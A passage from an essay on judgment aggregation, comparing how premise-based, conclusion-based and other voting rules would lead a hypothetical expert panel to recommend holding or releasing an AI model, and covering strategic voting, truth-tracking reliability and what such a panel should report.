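Under the *premise-based* rule, the panel votes on P and Q and derives R from the results, so Panel A recommends holding deployment. Under the *conclusion-based* rule, the panel votes only on R, so it recommends release and has no official view of the model or its safeguards. A *distance-based* rule picks the consistent set of answers closest to what the members said. By the earlier count, accepting all three statements overrides eight individual answers, accepting only P or only Q overrides ten, and accepting nothing overrides 13, so the panel again recommends holding deployment.

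| Rule | P | Q | R | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | Accept | Accept | Accept, by inference | Hold |
| Vote on the conclusion | No view | No view | Reject | Release |
| Fewest overridden answers | Accept | Accept | Accept | Hold |
| Most common complete set of answers | Accept | Accept | Accept | Hold |
| More than two-thirds support for each statement | Accept | Accept | Open | None |

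Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, analyse the same pattern of seven votes in the case of a city council deciding whether to build a harbour. They show that the first three rules in the table differ only in how much weight they give to answers on the conclusion. Suppose an answer on R counts *w* times as much as an answer on P or Q. The weighted total of overridden answers is then 2 + 2 + 4*w* if the panel accepts everything, and 2 + 5 + 3*w* if it accepts only P or only Q. The first total is lower when *w* is below three. Premise voting sets *w* at zero, the count of overridden answers sets it at one, and conclusion voting makes it very large. Anyone who wants Panel A to recommend release therefore has to argue that the members' answers on R should count more than three times as much as their answers on P or Q.

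The two-thirds rule leaves R open, but a reader who knows the agreed rule will draw the conclusion that the panel didn't.

Voting on the premises can be less cautious than voting on the conclusion. The agreed rule might say to hold deployment when *either* P or Q is met. If three of the seven members rejected both conditions, two accepted only P and two accepted only Q, each condition would lose by five votes to two. Premise voting would then result in release, even though four members wanted to hold.

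The choice of rule can determine the advice, so the organisers should make it before they see any answers. Once the answers are known, people who want the model released will tend to argue for voting on the conclusion.

### Who decides what counts as a premise

If a panel votes on premises, someone still has to choose which premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out in *Democracy and Argument* that the result can depend on how far back in the argument the panel votes. Suppose Panel A's policy says that a model crosses the threshold if it could help with either a biological attack or a cyberattack. Of the five members who accept P, three are worried only about biology and two only about cyberattacks. P passes by five votes to two. If the organisers instead ask about each kind of attack separately, biology gets three of the seven votes and cyberattacks get two. Neither has a majority, so the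 panel finds that the model can't help with either and recommends release.

The order of voting also matters if the panel treats each result as binding on later ones. If Panel A votes on P, then Q, it has to accept R. If it votes on P, then R, it accepts P and rejects R. It must then reject Q and declare the safeguards adequate, although five of its seven members think they aren't. List notes that people disagree about whether this dependence on order is a fault. It lets a group give priority to its more fundamental judgments, but it also gives power to whoever sets the agenda.

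A commenter on *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post about Pettit's work, makes the same complaint. The commenter argues that if the organisers want to know whether the panel would release the model, they should ask that, and if they don't, someone should find out why.

Organisers can usually copy the conditions named in a published safety policy. If there isn't one, it makes sense to use the level of generality at which panel members have evidence. A biologist, for example, has evidence about biological attacks but little about "dangerous capabilities" in general. If the organisers collected answers at more than one level, they can also calculate the result at each and report whether it changes.

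### Voting strategically

Premise voting gives some members a reason to lie. The two members of Panel A who accept only P want the developer to release the model. If both pretend to reject P, support for P falls from five votes to three and the panel recommends release. Voting on the conclusion removes this incentive, because a member who wants a release can do no better than vote for it.

List gives a historical example from the political theorist Jon Elster. In 1789 the French Constituent Assembly had to decide whether to have two legislative chambers. The moderates wanted a stable regime and thought a second chamber would provide it. The reactionaries also thought it would, but they didn't want stability. The radicals wanted stability but thought a second chamber would undermine it. The three groups were about the same size, so a majority wanted stability and a majority expected a second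 chamber to bring it. The Assembly voted only on the second chamber and rejected it. List observes that a vote on those two premises would have produced the opposite result if everyone had been honest, but either group of opponents could have prevented that by misreporting one belief.

Counting overridden answers is even easier to manipulate in Panel A. If one of the two members who accept only P pretends to reject all three statements, accepting all three and accepting only Q tie at nine overridden answers each. If the other member does the same, the advice becomes release. Under the two-thirds rule, the panel judges each statement separately, so a lie about P can't change its answer on R. But any member who accepts P can remove the finding that the model is dangerous by pretending to reject P, since P has exactly the five votes it needs.

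How much this matters depends on what members want. In a 2007 paper on strategic voting, Dietrich and List show that premise voting is safe only when members care about the panel's reasons (its answers on P and Q) and not about its advice. A member who cares about both may still gain by lying. If members care only about the advice, premise voting and conclusion voting lead to the same recommendation in equilibrium. On Panel A, the four members who want a release would reject both P and Q, and the other three would accept both. Each premise would fail by four votes to three, and the panel would recommend release, just as if it had voted on R. But the published record would be worse, because it would show majorities judging that the model is below the threshold and that its safeguards are adequate, when five of the seven members believe the opposite in each case.

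Terzopoulou and Endriss consider other motives in *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*. Members who want the panel to be right have no reason to lie if the organisers combine the answers in the most accurate way. Members who want credit for agreeing with the panel will be honest as long as they don't know how the others have answered, but may copy the majority once they do. This is another reason to save everyone's private answers before showing any results. Members who want the panel to share their views may gain by skipping a question, because the most accurate method gives extra weight to people who concentrated on one question. Assigning the questions in advance prevents this.

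### Which rule finds the truth more often

If P and Q are matters of fact, you can also compare the rules by how often they give the right advice. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) did this in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, assuming that members judge each condition independently and are all equally likely to be right. Here is their model for seven members who are each right about each condition 60% of the time.

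| What is true | Right advice | Chance of it if the panel votes on the premises | Chance of it if the panel votes on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both P and Q | Hold | 50% | 22% |
| Only one of them | Release | 79% | 94% |
| Neither | Release | 92% | 98% |

If P and Q each have an even chance of being true, premise voting gives the right advice 75% of the time and conclusion voting 77%. This small advantage is little reason to prefer conclusion voting, because a panel that always said "release" without looking at the model would also be right 75% of the time, since release is right in three of the four equally likely cases. If the members are right 70% of the time instead, premise voting gives the right advice 88% of the time and conclusion voting 85%.

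Bovens and Rabinowicz find that this pattern holds generally. Conclusion voting can do better when the panel is small, its members are not much better than chance, and the conclusion is unlikely to be true. In most other cases premise voting does better. Premise voting is also always at least as good at reaching the right advice for the right reasons. With seven members who are right 60% of the time, its chance of doing so is 50%, compared with 22% for conclusion voting.

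These overall figures count a needless hold and a wrongful release as equally bad. In the example with even chances, premise voting becomes the better rule once a wrongful release is about 1.25 times as bad as a needless hold. If each condition has a 30% chance of being true, a wrongful release has to be about 3.6 times as bad. Hartmann and colleagues tested the opposite case, where wrongly accepting the conclusion is the worse mistake. Premise voting still did best with 11 members who were right 70% of the time and conditions that were each 70% likely.

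If both conditions are true and the group is very large, premise voting almost certainly gives the right advice when members are right more than 50% of the time. Counting overridden answers requires members to be right about 62% of the time, and conclusion voting requires the 71% mentioned earlier. In *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, Hartmann and Sprenger (2011) compare rules by how likely they are to get every statement right, not just the advice. They prove that if members do better than chance, premise voting is the best of the rules with no built-in leaning towards accepting or rejecting a condition. Choosing the most common complete set of answers is often only slightly less reliable, and it has the advantage that some members hold the position the panel adopts.

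The results rest on assumptions that an AI panel may not meet. If all seven members rely on the same faulty test of the safeguards, their votes on Q are closer to one opinion than to seven. If members are usually wrong about a condition, voting on it makes the group more likely to be wrong than a single member. The conditions may also be related. When Hartmann and colleagues allowed for this in a seven-member group, premise voting still did best if members were right two-thirds of the time, but if they were right 60% of the time, giving the conclusion some weight helped. Nobody has measured how often AI experts are right about questions like P and Q, so the theory only modestly supports voting on the premises.

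Instead of using a voting rule, an official who receives the individual answers could in principle start with a probability for each condition and update it on each member's answer. Hartmann and colleagues found that premise voting came close to this ideal in a typical 11-member group. They also found that an official who underestimated the members' competence made much worse decisions than one who overestimated it. That is reassuring for officials who trust their advisers, but only if the advisers are independent and better than chance.

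### Letting specialists judge their own part

Panels can often improve on all these figures by dividing the work. In List's example, when 20 people each judge two conditions and are right 60% of the time, the chance of a correct majority on each condition is about 76%. With two groups of ten specialists, who each judge a single condition and are right 70% of the time, it rises to about 85%, even though half as many people vote on each condition.

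Terzopoulou and Endriss worked out the best weights for a panel that mixes specialists and generalists. Someone who is right with probability *p* should get a weight of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). By this formula, one specialist who is right 80% of the time outweighs three generalists who are each right 60% of the time. The formula is hard to apply to a panel on AI strategy because, again, nobody knows these percentages.

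Dividing the work can lead a panel to overrule all its members. The biologist and the security engineer from the earlier example would both release the model, because one trusts the safeguards and the other doubts the danger. But if the biologist decides P and the engineer decides Q, the panel holds the model back. That may well be the right decision, because each member's case for release relies on a guess about the other's subject.

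Panel members could also talk to each other. A commenter on the forum post recommends combining evidence rather than opinions, and gives an example. Two people each see a different coin land heads. Each gives a 50% chance that both coins are heads, so their average is 50%, but once they tell each other what they saw, they both know that both coins are heads. A vote is useful for the disagreement that remains after members have shared what they know.

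### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Sometimes a panel agrees on what to do only because its members disagree about both what will happen and how good each outcome would be. Suppose Rosa and Theo both want their laboratory to pause development. Rosa thinks rival laboratories will join the pause, which would make everyone safer, but she fears that pausing alone would let a less careful laboratory take the lead. Theo thinks the rivals will carry on. He believes that pausing alone would set an example and do little harm, but that a general pause would delay medical advances and lead to many deaths. They score the outcomes on a scale where not pausing is worth zero.

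| | Chance that rivals also pause | Value of pausing if they do | Value of pausing if they don't | Expected value of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 90% | +1 | −5 | +0.4 |
| Theo | 10% | −5 | +1 | +0.4 |
| *Average beliefs and values* | 50% | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Rosa's expected value for a pause is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, and Theo's calculation is the same with the outcomes reversed. Rosa and Theo both favour a pause, but averaging their probabilities and values separately makes a pause look like a bad idea whatever the rivals do.

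Averaging the values assumes that a point on the scale means the same to both of them, which is hard to check. A simpler test is to ask what each would want if they agreed on the facts. Rosa favours a pause only if the chance that rivals join is above five-sixths, and Theo only if it is below one-sixth. No single probability meets both conditions, so if they exchanged evidence and came to agree on one, they would no longer both favour a pause. If it fell between one-sixth and five-sixths, neither would.

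The usual objection to overruling Rosa and Theo is the *Pareto principle*, that a group should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, shows how easily this principle conflicts with deciding by agreed reasons. Economists already knew from work by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser that the principle can fail when people differ in both beliefs and values, as Rosa and Theo do, but Nehring shows that differences in belief are enough.

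In his example, two partners consider an investment that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. As in the earlier two-step attack, one partner gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives 10% and 90%. Each therefore sees a 9% chance of success, just below the 10% needed to break even, and would refuse. But if they average their probabilities for each event, the chance of success becomes 25% and the investment looks excellent.

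Yes-or-no votes produce the same conflict. Suppose a safety policy says to hold deployment if a model shows at least two of four warning signs. Three reviewers all see the first sign, and each also sees one that the others don't.

| | Sign 1 | Sign 2 | Sign 3 | Sign 4 | Hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
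| Third reviewer | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Majority on each sign* | Yes | No | No | No | *No* |

All three reviewers want to hold the model, but the panel finds only one warning sign, so it releases the model. Changing the threshold can't rule out such conflicts. Nehring proves that with a rule like this, every method of judging the signs separately will overrule a unanimous panel for some combination of answers, unless it always follows the same member. The same is true of any policy with at least five conditions, none of which is necessary or sufficient on its own, as long as meeting more conditions never counts against holding.

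Nehring thinks partners investing their own money should respect their unanimous preference not to invest, because each of them expects to lose it. But if the same two people were trustees investing for a child, he argues, their shared preference would carry no weight in itself, and they should instead go by their judgments about the two events, which support the investment. He admits this is odd, since either trustee, acting alone on the same beliefs, would be right to refuse. The argument is easier to accept for the biologist and the engineer, who know different things, than for trustees who have already shared all their information and still disagree.

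Members of an AI safety panel act as trustees, because most of the people at risk aren't in the room, so a unanimous vote isn't enough to end the discussion. If the votes on the conditions point the other way, the organisers should show the panel both results and ask each member what they are relying on. With the three reviewers, this would probably bring out four warning signs, each seen by at least one of them, and I expect few people would then want the model released.

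### Whether a panel has to be consistent

A developer can't act on all of Panel A's results, because it must either release the model or hold it. Some people doubt that a panel's answers need to fit together. One commenter on the forum post argues that there is no such thing as "the" majority, because different people make up the majority on each question. That correctly describes how Panel A's results came about, but it doesn't resolve the developer's choice.

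Pettit's argument about groups with a specific brief covers expert policy panels, juries and awards committees. According to the post, he also applies it to political movements whose members would leave if the movement's positions were inconsistent. Bovens and Rabinowicz link voting on reasons to accountability because it lets outsiders challenge a decision by challenging the reasons for it, which a vote on the conclusion alone hides.

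The opposing view is that a group should agree on what to do and leave the reasons to its members. Dietrich and List associate this view with conclusion voting and what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "incompletely theorized" decisions. Its advantage is that people who will never agree on the reasons can still act together.

A laboratory's board needs to agree only on the action when the step takes little time or money and is easy to reverse. If seven directors want another week of testing for seven different reasons, they should have it. To release a model under a published safety policy, however, the board has to show that the policy's conditions allow it. The board will also need a record of its reasons so it can tell later whether new evidence changes the decision. Of the four members of Panel A who would release the model, two trust the safeguards. If an outsider breaks those safeguards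 a month later, these two should change their minds, and the vote becomes five to two for holding. A board that had recorded only the four-to-three vote wouldn't know that its decision depended on the safeguards.

A government adviser has more freedom, because somebody else makes the decision. The adviser can report that the panel split into three consistent positions and explain what the minister would have to believe to adopt each one. The summary of expert opinion doesn't have to be consistent as long as the minister's eventual reasons are. But the panel's findings do have to be consistent if they have legal force. Hartmann and Sprenger give the example of a job applicant who can contest a correct rejection because the reason for it was mistaken. A developer could do the same if a regulator blocked its model on contradictory grounds.

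### What to report

Whatever rule the panel uses, a reader should be able to see the contradiction and work out how much the rule affected the recommendation. Here is a report for Panel A, assuming that it chose premise voting in advance and that the organisers followed up with everyone.

| Item | Entry for Panel A |
|---|---|
| Joint counts | Three members accept P, Q and R; two accept only P; two accept only Q |
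| Contradictions | Majorities accept P and Q but reject R; no member is incoherent |
| Diagnosed cause | Real disagreement about the model and its safeguards; follow-up with all seven members found no slips or misreadings |
| Rule used | Votes on P and Q, because the developer's policy names these conditions |
| Recommendation | Hold deployment, based on two votes of five to two |
| What other rules would have recommended | Vote on R: release, by four to three. Fewest overridden answers: hold. Two-thirds threshold: no recommendation |
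| Dissents | Two members would release the model because they trust the safeguards, and two because they think it is below the threshold |

The joint counts matter most, because anyone with them can recalculate the rest. If publishing the counts would reveal who said what, the organisers can give them to an outside checker and publish only the other rows, with the dissents merged or left out if necessary. Otherwise, dissenters should write their own entries and say what evidence would change their minds. Here, the recommendation would change if two of the five members who consider the safeguards inadequate came to trust them, so a new test of the safeguards might be more useful than another vote.
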